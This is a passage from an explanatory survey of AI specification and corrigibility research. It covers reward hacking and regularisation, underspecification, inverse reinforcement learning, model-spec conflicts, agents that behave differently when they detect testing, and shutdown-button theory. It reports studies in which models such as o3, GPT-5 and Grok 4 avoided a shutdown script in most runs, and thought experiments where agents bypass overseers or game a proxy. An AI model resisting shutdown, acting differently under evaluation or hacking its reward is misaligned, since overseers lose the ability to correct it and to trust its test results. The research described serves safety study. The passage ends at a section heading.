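The step-by-step version can still limit the expected cost if each step has its own cost, which depends only on the action at that step. If the trusted distribution's expected cost is at most C per step, then the expected total cost over T steps is at most TC/q, or 0.03 in the example. This assumption excludes disasters that take several steps to bring about, such as the one above. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes under an assumption of this type, and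 gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which makes the computation manageable. Whether the assumption about costs is true remains an open question.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of trusted distribution. If that distribution came from human players of CoastRunners who circled in the lagoon in one game out of 10,000, a quantilizer over whole games with q = 0.1 would do so in at most one out of 1,000. If it came from an earlier agent that had already found the lagoon, the bound would be useless.

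### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models already use a looser version of this idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on it. Several reward models can fit the same comparisons. If this training goes on too long without restraint, the language model produces nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the original model, a technique called regularisation.

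Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a theoretical reason why this works and propose a different penalty. They first redefine reward hacking, because they find the definition by Skalse and colleagues too restrictive for real proxies. Designers usually choose a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind. For instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commuting times as long as people drive the way they normally do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that a trusted "base policy" encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

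They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and a bound of this kind follows in a few steps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error, which has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy. A new policy visits situations in different proportions, so its average error may no longer be zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in the average error, and this gives

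$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\mu_0(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1\right)^2$$

Here μ₀(s, a) and μ(s, a) are the shares of time that the base policy and the new policy spend taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Chi-squared (χ²) measures how much these shares differ.

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the square root is 0.3, so a policy that gains 0.4 standard deviations on the proxy gains at least 0.125 standard deviations on the true reward. If the policy moves further from the base policy, so that χ² = 1, the square root rises to 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.5 then gives a negative bound, which doesn't guarantee any improvement. The policy is provably better than the base policy whenever its proxy gain exceeds the square root.

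The same formula applies to a quantilizer that makes a single choice. It makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so χ² is at most 1/q − 1, or 9 when q = 0.1. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the top tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. The guaranteed true gain is then about half a standard deviation when r = 0.9, but no gain is guaranteed when r = 0.8. Taylor's guarantee requires a small hidden cost under the trusted distribution, while that of Laidlaw and colleagues requires a strong correlation between proxy and true reward.

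Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in how often the agent encounters each situation. Developers usually penalise changes in the probabilities of the agent's actions, measured by the KL divergence. But a policy that rarely acts differently may still end up in very different situations, just as a single different turn at a junction can take a car to another city. Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with χ², which increases more sharply when the new policy enters situations that the base policy hardly ever meets. If a new policy raises the frequency of some situation from one in a million to one in a hundred, that situation adds about 100 to χ² but only about 0.09 to the KL divergence. A proxy is most likely to be wrong in such rare situations, since the designer never had them in mind.

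They tested the penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and on a language model trained from human feedback. Penalising the difference in situations gave a higher true reward than penalising the difference in actions in all of them, and χ² was usually less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. In practice, a second network has to estimate how far the two policies differ, so the theorem does not strictly cover the trained agent.

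The correlation r is also part of the trusted base. Calculating it requires the true reward for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. For a language model, people can estimate this reward by judging a sample of ordinary answers, and the estimate of r is as good as their judgement. If they consistently overrate confident answers, for example, they will overestimate r, and the agent will move further from the base policy than the guarantee allows.

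*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of unhackability to just two policies, the best policy under a proxy corrected with feedback and a trusted reference policy. It proves that if the best policy scores higher than the reference policy on the corrected proxy, it is at least as good on the true reward. This is enough for a developer choosing between the two. However, training seldom finds the exact best policy, and the result does not cover policies that only come close to it.

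## Models that fit the same data and behave differently

The designer of a reward function writes it down, but for many trained networks the specification consists mostly of examples, and the network has to give the right answers on data like those it learned from. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed that many networks can meet such a specification equally well and still behave differently in use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on examples held out for testing.

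Let P be the distribution that the training examples come from, and let ℓ measure the error of a prediction. The expected error of a predictor f is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The solution set contains every available predictor whose expected error is close to the lowest possible. A good score on held-out data is evidence that f belongs to this set, and it supports a statistical guarantee about f's average error on new data from P. The score doesn't limit how much the members of the set differ on data that isn't from P.

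### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. An infected person passes the disease on at a rate β per day when everyone else is susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average, so the recovery rate is 1/D. The number of infected people then changes at the rate

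$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days, whether the infection and recovery rates are 0.4 and 0.2 per day or 0.3 and 0.1.

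The two epidemics separate once susceptible people become scarce. Infections peak when new infections equal recoveries, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). Solving the equations for the infected share at that moment gives

$$\frac{I_{\max}}{N} = 1 - \frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

For the first pair of rates, βD is 2 and about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak. For the second pair, βD is 3 and the peak is about 30 per cent, which would require twice as many hospital beds. Rates of 1.2 and 1 also fit the early counts, but give a peak of only 1.5 per cent.

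When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program started. They had generated the data from the environment model's own equations, so the model did not cause this. More early counts would only have made the estimate of the growth rate, 0.2, more precise, but a different kind of data does help. If doctors find that patients stay infectious for five days, the recovery rate is 0.2, so the infection rate must be 0.4. Epidemiologists who advise governments use such outside evidence about the course of the disease and how often people meet.

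### Fifty image classifiers and ten retina networks

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, while the epidemic model has two, so nobody can write down the network's solution set. D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the same photographs from the ImageNet collection, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the examples. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, and repeated the last stage of its training 30 times with different seeds and starting values.

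They then ran stress tests on the networks to check requirements that the ordinary test set does not cover. Some of these tests used heavily distorted ImageNet test photographs, and one, ObjectNet, used new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
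| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. A copy's score on the ordinary test also poorly predicted its score on the distorted images, so a developer could not have used the ordinary results to pick the copy that would do best on distorted images.

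Still, all the copies share most of the loss of accuracy. If their scores on pixelated images follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 would reach roughly 25 per cent, far below 76. Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but only part of why they all do badly. However, changing the seed explores only a small part of the solution set, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, and other networks in the set may do much better or worse.

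The medical experiment used a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The versions' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the stress test than on the ordinary test. The stress test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, which alone would produce some extra variation, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave probabilities of disease that were almost equally reliable for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the fifth, so chance would determine which version a clinic using the fifth camera received.

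Underspecification differs from a conflict between the test score and the intended behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so a network that ignored them would have scored lower, and every well-trained copy would probably share the fault. With the retina networks, by contrast, a version that handled the new camera well could have scored just as high on the test, but nothing in the training procedure favoured it.

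Requiring a network to pass a stress test shrinks the solution set. The clinic can collect images from the fifth camera and reject the versions that handle them badly, usually with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The remaining versions may still handle images from a sixth camera badly. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that the ordinary evaluation does not guarantee, but people can test only for behaviours they have thought of.

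### Rewards inferred from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a designer tries to infer a reward function from what people do instead of writing one. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal, and found that the set is usually large.

Suppose a woman walks to work over a bridge with a café at the far end, although the main road is just as short. She may like the bridge or she may like the café. Her choice also fits a reward of zero for everything, because every route then earns zero and hers is optimal. The same is true of any other behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out that zero is always a solution, as the summary *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes.

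One suggestion is to choose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, because its margin is zero. But if rewards may range from −1 to 1 and someone takes a bridge route instead of a road, the method would give the bridge 1 and the road −1, even if that person only slightly prefers the bridge.

How often she takes each route is more informative. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational: they choose better options more often, but not always. For a single choice between two routes with rewards r₁ and r₂, the assumption is

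$$\frac{P(\text{route 1})}{P(\text{route 2})} = e^{(r_1-r_2)/\lambda}$$

where λ measures how random her choices are. If λ is 1 and she takes the bridge on 73 per cent of days, the bridge route is worth 1 more to her than the road. A reward of zero would predict 50 per cent, so it no longer fits.

With choices that have later consequences, some ambiguity returns. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers a noisily rational agent whose policy π is known exactly. The rewards that explain the policy are those of the form

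$$r(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where T gives the probability of each next state and γ is the discount factor. The function v is arbitrary, so there is one free number for every state. The terms with v are a shaping bonus like the one that provably cannot change the best policy in reinforcement learning. Since it does not affect behaviour, behaviour cannot reveal it.

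This matters when the environment changes. If the city closes the café, a robot that fetches the woman's coffee needs to know whether she valued the café or the bridge. But a change can also supply the missing evidence. If the city moves the café to the main road and she still takes the bridge, she probably likes the bridge.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general version of this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If the same noisily rational agent acts in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, an observer can recover its reward up to a constant. The reward has to fit the formula in both environments, with a separate v for each. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations for the 20 unknown values of v, which is usually enough if the environments differ in the right way. Repainting the bridge, for example, would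 not help. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the method fails when one bonus in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one, because the observations then fit both rewards.

These theorems assume that the observer knows the policy exactly, which would take unlimited data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how accurately one can estimate a reward from a finite record of behaviour. It makes the problem well defined by using a least-squares rule to select one reward from the solution set. This rule is a mathematical convention and gives no evidence that the person has the selected reward rather than another in the set.

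### Rational and anti-rational agents

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred about a person's preferences without assuming that the person is noisily rational. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy p(R). Any reward fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

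Now define the opposite planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p makes the reward as large as possible, −p makes it as small as possible. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R)$$

A rational woman who likes the bridge takes the same route as an anti-rational woman who hates it and always picks what she hates. Moving the café would not help us tell them apart, because they would act alike in every city. Asking them would not help either, because an answer is also behaviour, and both would give the same one.

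When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The program for −p and −R needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as long as the one for p and R. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as a reward that is always zero paired with a planner that ignores it, or a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. They require little more than a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved these results for any reasonable programming language. They also conjectured, with supporting arguments, that realistic explanations are longer because they have to specify the person's biases as well.

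The fully anti-rational woman is easy to exclude in practice, since hardly anyone believes that such people exist. Less extreme cases are harder. If a man misses his train every Monday because he leaves home late, a program that assumes noisy rationality may infer that he likes missing trains, while one that allows for poor planning may infer that he wants to catch them. His behaviour fits both, and choosing between them requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which no amount of observation can supply. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree when they judge each other's aims, and that a few might be enough to infer the rest from data.

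This argument does not affect the theorem of Cao and colleagues, because they assume a particular planner and infer only the reward. Developers who train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers typically do the same, assuming that people more often choose the answer they value more. From the comparisons alone, developers cannot tell a real preference for long answers from a bias towards them.

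### Written specifications for language models

Developers of language models also write down how a model should behave, as in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents give principles and examples in ordinary language rather than formal specifications, so judging whether a reply complies requires interpretation.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations where such principles conflict. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, without any caveats. Zhang and colleagues then collected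 replies from twelve models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 220,000 (roughly 73 per cent) produced a significant disagreement between at least two of the models, and over 70,000 (roughly 23 per cent) produced substantial divergence across most of them. The rates would be much lower in ordinary conversation, since Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to cause disagreement. Models from different companies also have different specifications and training data, so their disagreement does not show that any one specification is unclear.

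The better evidence comes from five OpenAI models that share a specification. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the specification and decided whether each reply complied. By majority vote, all five models failed in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios where they disagreed little and in 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. If five different replies all violate the specification, the specification may be at fault. But the 9.7 per cent figure rises to 49.4 per cent if an objection from a single judge is enough.

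The judges often disagreed. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 per cent of replies, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and one of the OpenAI models wrote it. The judge o3 found that the reply complied with the specification because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet found that it did not comply because leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum less accurate. The specification does not settle whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

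Some of the examples that Zhang and colleagues describe show problems that formal specifications also have. One principle requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. For some requests, every reply violates one of these principles, so the specification is unsatisfiable for them. In another example, a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the models declined, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected, and the judges accepted every reply. The specification is weak here, as many program specifications are. The curriculum example shows a problem that formal specifications don't have, because the judges couldn't agree on the solution set. A formal specification has a definite solution set, even if it is unwelcome or hard to compute.

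### Behaviour in tests and in use

Even a perfectly clear specification would leave the problem of finding out whether a model follows it outside the tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives conditions under which tests of behaviour cannot settle this. He uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for the case in which two hypotheses about a model's norms predict exactly the same test results. His theorem makes three assumptions:

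- The evaluator observes only a finite set of possible interactions.
- The model's policy may depend on a signal correlated with being tested, such as the format of the prompt.
- At least two of the hypotheses lead to the same behaviour in all the tested interactions and to different behaviour elsewhere.

The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's questions and the model's answers. These probabilities are the same under the two hypotheses throughout the test, so each possible record is as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Therefore, no method of analysing the records can distinguish the hypotheses, and repeating the same tests does not help.

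The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which would be enough without the second and holds for nearly any finite test. A calculator that gets a single untested sum wrong passes the same tests as a perfect one, but this is rarely a reason to distrust calculators. If an evaluator draws test questions at random from those in real use, and the model has no sign that it is being tested, a long run of tests without a failure puts a likely upper bound on how often the model misbehaves, even though it does not identify the model's norms.

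The signal removes this limit. Santos-Grueiro simulated agents that cross a grid with pools of lava. A bridge on the grid always had guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoided the lava. The other avoided it when it detected guardrails and otherwise took a dangerous shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first failed in 0.009 per cent of runs and the second in 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the second in 48.4 per cent.

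Santos-Grueiro wrote the second agent's rule himself, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but does not show how often training produces such agents. An evaluator who suspected that the agent was responding to the guardrails could also expose it quickly, because it would have about two chances in a million of getting through 20 runs under the conditions of real use without failing. Exposing an agent is harder when it responds to a signal the evaluator has not noticed.

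He also derives a bound on how far behaviour can change between testing and use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, assuming that both are equally likely beforehand. It is zero if the observations give no clue. For any set of actions, the difference V between its probability in tests and in use satisfies

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

If I is 0.005, no action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in use than in tests, so making tests resemble real use has a provable benefit. But a 10-point increase is large if the action is disastrous. If a model can always recognise a test, I is about 0.69, so the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Evaluators also have to estimate I, which is hard when a model reads long prompts and may pick up clues they miss.

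To show that a language model can have such a policy, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to answer with one label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described deployment. On new questions with the same instructions, it gave the right label every time. When he reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and neither label in two thirds of cases. It gave the evaluation label about as often for evaluation (458 times) as for deployment (501 times), so it had evidently learned to react to particular phrases. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can make behaviour depend on a test's wording, but weak evidence about models that recognise tests in general.

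Santos-Grueiro concludes that verifying a model's norms would require evidence beyond its answers, such as its internal representations. This evidence could distinguish two models that answer every test question alike, just as measuring how long patients stay infectious distinguishes the two epidemics. Researchers would have to know which internal features accompany good behaviour everywhere and which accompany it only in tests, and he describes this as an open problem.

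## Requiring an agent to accept shutdown

Since tests and proofs leave some doubt about what an agent will do in use, its developers need a way to stop it. Stopping an ordinary program is easy. But an agent that plans ahead to maximise some quantity has a reason to keep running, because it will usually achieve less of that quantity once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. They ask what utility function would make an agent behave this way. (A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the agent maximises the expected score.)

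They study an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have written a normal utility function U_N, which describes the agent's task and may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five requirements:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
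3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or make someone else press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

### Compensation for being switched off

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10, shutting down on request is worth 2, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent then expects a utility of 6. If it can disable the button and lose only 1 by doing so, it gets 9, so it will disable the button. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent expects 15 if it leaves the button alone and gets 20 if it makes sure that somebody presses it. An agent that cannot reach the button might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

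Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong proposed, sets the compensation for shutdown at exactly the right level. Let a be the agent's action before anyone has had a chance to press the button. Then

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};\,a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{pressed};\,a]$$

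If shutting down is worth 2, f adds 8, so the agent gets 10 whether or not somebody presses the button. Disabling the button would reduce this to 9. In general, the agent's expected utility is E[U_N | not pressed; a] in both cases, so it will not give up any expected utility to change the probability that somebody presses the button. Once somebody has pressed it, f(a) is fixed and the agent can raise U only by raising U_S, so it shuts down.

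Soares and colleagues prove that this meets the first requirement. It also meets the fifth in a sense, because the agent acts like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button. But this false certainty makes it fail the requirement on other agents. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey the shutdown button would lower U_N by 0.01. The agent leaves that feature out to avoid the loss. U_S may include a huge penalty for runaway machines, but f(a) offsets the whole penalty, so the agent makes the same choice however small the loss and however great the damage.

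The agent can also benefit from having the button pressed when its task would go badly. Suppose the task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would remove an arm that presses the button on heads. The agent may therefore have an incentive to cause or prevent its shutdown, so the second and third requirements fail too.

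*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses a later version by Taylor, called causal indifference, which handles both examples. It scores each action in two imagined cases, one where an outside force keeps the button up and one where it pushes the button down, and adds the scores. The agent no longer gains anything from the arm, because holding the button up does not change the coin. The machines' shutdown command is now worthwhile, because the agent also has to do well when the button is down. But the agent still has no incentive to inform the people who decide whether to press the button.

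These methods also need a definition of safe shutdown, which Soares and colleagues consider a hard problem in itself. If an agent constructing a building stops controlling the machinery at once, it might endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has started could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

### A robot that waits for approval

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the agent uncertain about what people want instead of compensating it. A robot considers an action worth U to a human. The robot's goal is to maximise her utility, but only she knows U. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

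Suppose the robot believes that U is +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. A rational human lets the robot proceed only if U is +4, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The robot gains 2 by waiting, which is the expected harm that the human prevents. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting for a rational human, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. The inequality holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is strict if the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful, so in that case the robot has a positive incentive to keep its off switch working.

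This changes if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 2.4(1 − e) − 2e, or 2.4 − 4.4e, which is more than 0.4 when e is below about 45 per cent. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's belief about U | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 with 60%, −5 with 40% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
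| +4 with 90%, −5 with 10% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
| +4 with 99%, −5 with 1% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| +4 with certainty | 4 | 4 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the human's utility will let the human decide whether to switch it off only if the human is perfectly rational. Sometimes we want the robot to ignore the human. They give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone, which should not show her a big red off switch. However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain about the human's utility will be too inefficient to be useful.

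The robot also has to be uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction but does not yet know what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It belongs in the last row of the table because every utility function it considers possible favours drugging people, and it would treat their objections as mistakes.

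Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough to ensure that a robot accepts shutdown if the two see different things. Suppose a robot installs software updates. The robot sees test results, which are equally likely to be green or amber, and the human sees user reports, which are equally likely to be good or bad. A green update is worth +4 whatever the user report. An amber update is worth +4 if the report is good and −5 if it is bad.

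The human cannot see the test results. If the robot always waits, she rejects every update with a bad report, because such updates are worth −0.5 on average, and the expected value is 2. If the robot installs green updates without asking and waits only with amber ones, the expected value is 3. The robot does better by bypassing her half the time, even though it shares her goal completely. In this example, showing her the test results would remove the reason to bypass her. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving either side more information can make the AI wait either more or less.

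### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that such agents are hard to design, and the theorems do not assume a particular utility function.

The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or press it. Suppose the probability of shutdown is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it interferes and 0.9 if it presses. If the agent prefers what it expects from running to what it expects from shutting down, it interferes, because this makes the preferred result more likely. If it prefers shutting down, it presses the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the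 six assumptions behind this result:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which others are available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and the same holds for indifference.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
- Shifting probability between results to which it is indifferent makes no difference to it.
- It predicts its later choices and works backwards from them to its present one.
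- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

An agent can avoid the conclusion under these assumptions only if it has no preference between running and shutting down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises another of Thornley's proofs as showing that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. For example, suppose an agent can rank all its options and is indifferent between shutting down and a run in which it collects 10 coins. It prefers 11 coins to 10, so it must also prefer a run with 11 coins to shutting down, and will interfere with the button to get it. Utility indifference avoids this only by recalculating the compensation for every action.

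*The Shutdown Problem* adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to manipulate the shutdown button. If an agent earns 1 at every step, its future is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, so the more patient agent would lose ten times as much by being shut down.

### Incomplete preferences and shutdown requests

Thornley proposes an agent that cannot rank all its options. It can prefer 11 coins to 10 but have no preference between shutting down and getting either amount. More precisely, it has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it tries to do well in a run of any given length but does not prefer longer runs to shorter ones.

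In 2026 experiments that Thorstad reviews, Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards such preferences in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. The training rewarded them for choosing at random between long and short runs and for collecting as many coins as possible in each. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this requirement reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent makes the run long and collects 100. Cullen and colleagues' ideal agent makes it long half the time and collects 50.5 on average, although it scores 100 per cent on their measure of usefulness, which compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Thorstad is right that performance falls, but an agent that always extends its run for more coins is the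 kind Thornley wants to avoid, so some loss is unavoidable. An agent with these preferences has no reason to sacrifice coins for a longer run, but when it can delay shutdown without sacrificing any, it still does so half the time, which an owner may not want.

Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's theorem applies to the cases that matter most, in which people urgently ask an agent to stop because it might cause a catastrophe. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something it found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A request can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and it gives an agent that cares about people's wishes a reason to comply. Such an agent is not indifferent between respecting a request and resisting it, so it no longer satisfies the last of the six assumptions.

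The theorem is still valid, but it does not show that an agent would resist such a request. Thorstad argues that showing this would require a further assumption, which would itself need defending, that the agent is badly confused about people's wishes or hardly cares about them. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the theorem to argue that a catastrophe is likely. It is less helpful for guaranteeing shutdown, which would require proof that the agent cares enough about people's wishes and treats the request as evidence of them.

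In experiments, whether language models accept shutdown has depended heavily on how their instructions are worded. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad describes, thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to let the shutdown happen. This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, but the evidence comes from a single harmless task.

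### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a property of agents and humans together that guarantees a good result. They call it shutdown instructability, and it has three parts:

- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and everything it has built shut down.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever she would expect continuing to be worse, given what she knows. The agent must not undermine this, for example by deceiving her.
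- Caution: the expected utility of shutting down is at least zero, where zero is a neutral result.

These conditions ensure that the agent's expected utility to the human is at least zero. She requests shutdown whenever she expects continuing to be worse, and the agent obeys, so the expected result is at least as good as shutting down. Caution ensures that shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero. Without caution, an agent could take over a hospital's life-support machines, making shutdown so harmful that even a vigilant human would never switch it off.

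Some kinds of manipulation are still possible. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates the human into giving it more computing power. The human might still be better off overall, so a vigilant human would not have to stop the agent.

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference, under several assumptions, achieves only a weaker property, in which the agent obeys the requests that actually occur but might disobey others. They also propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions. The algorithm meets these conditions by construction, but vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that anyone who had that function could simply have the agent maximise it. They suggest approximations that need less information, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of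 the human, but the theorem requires vigilance with probability one.

### Nayebi's five ranked utilities

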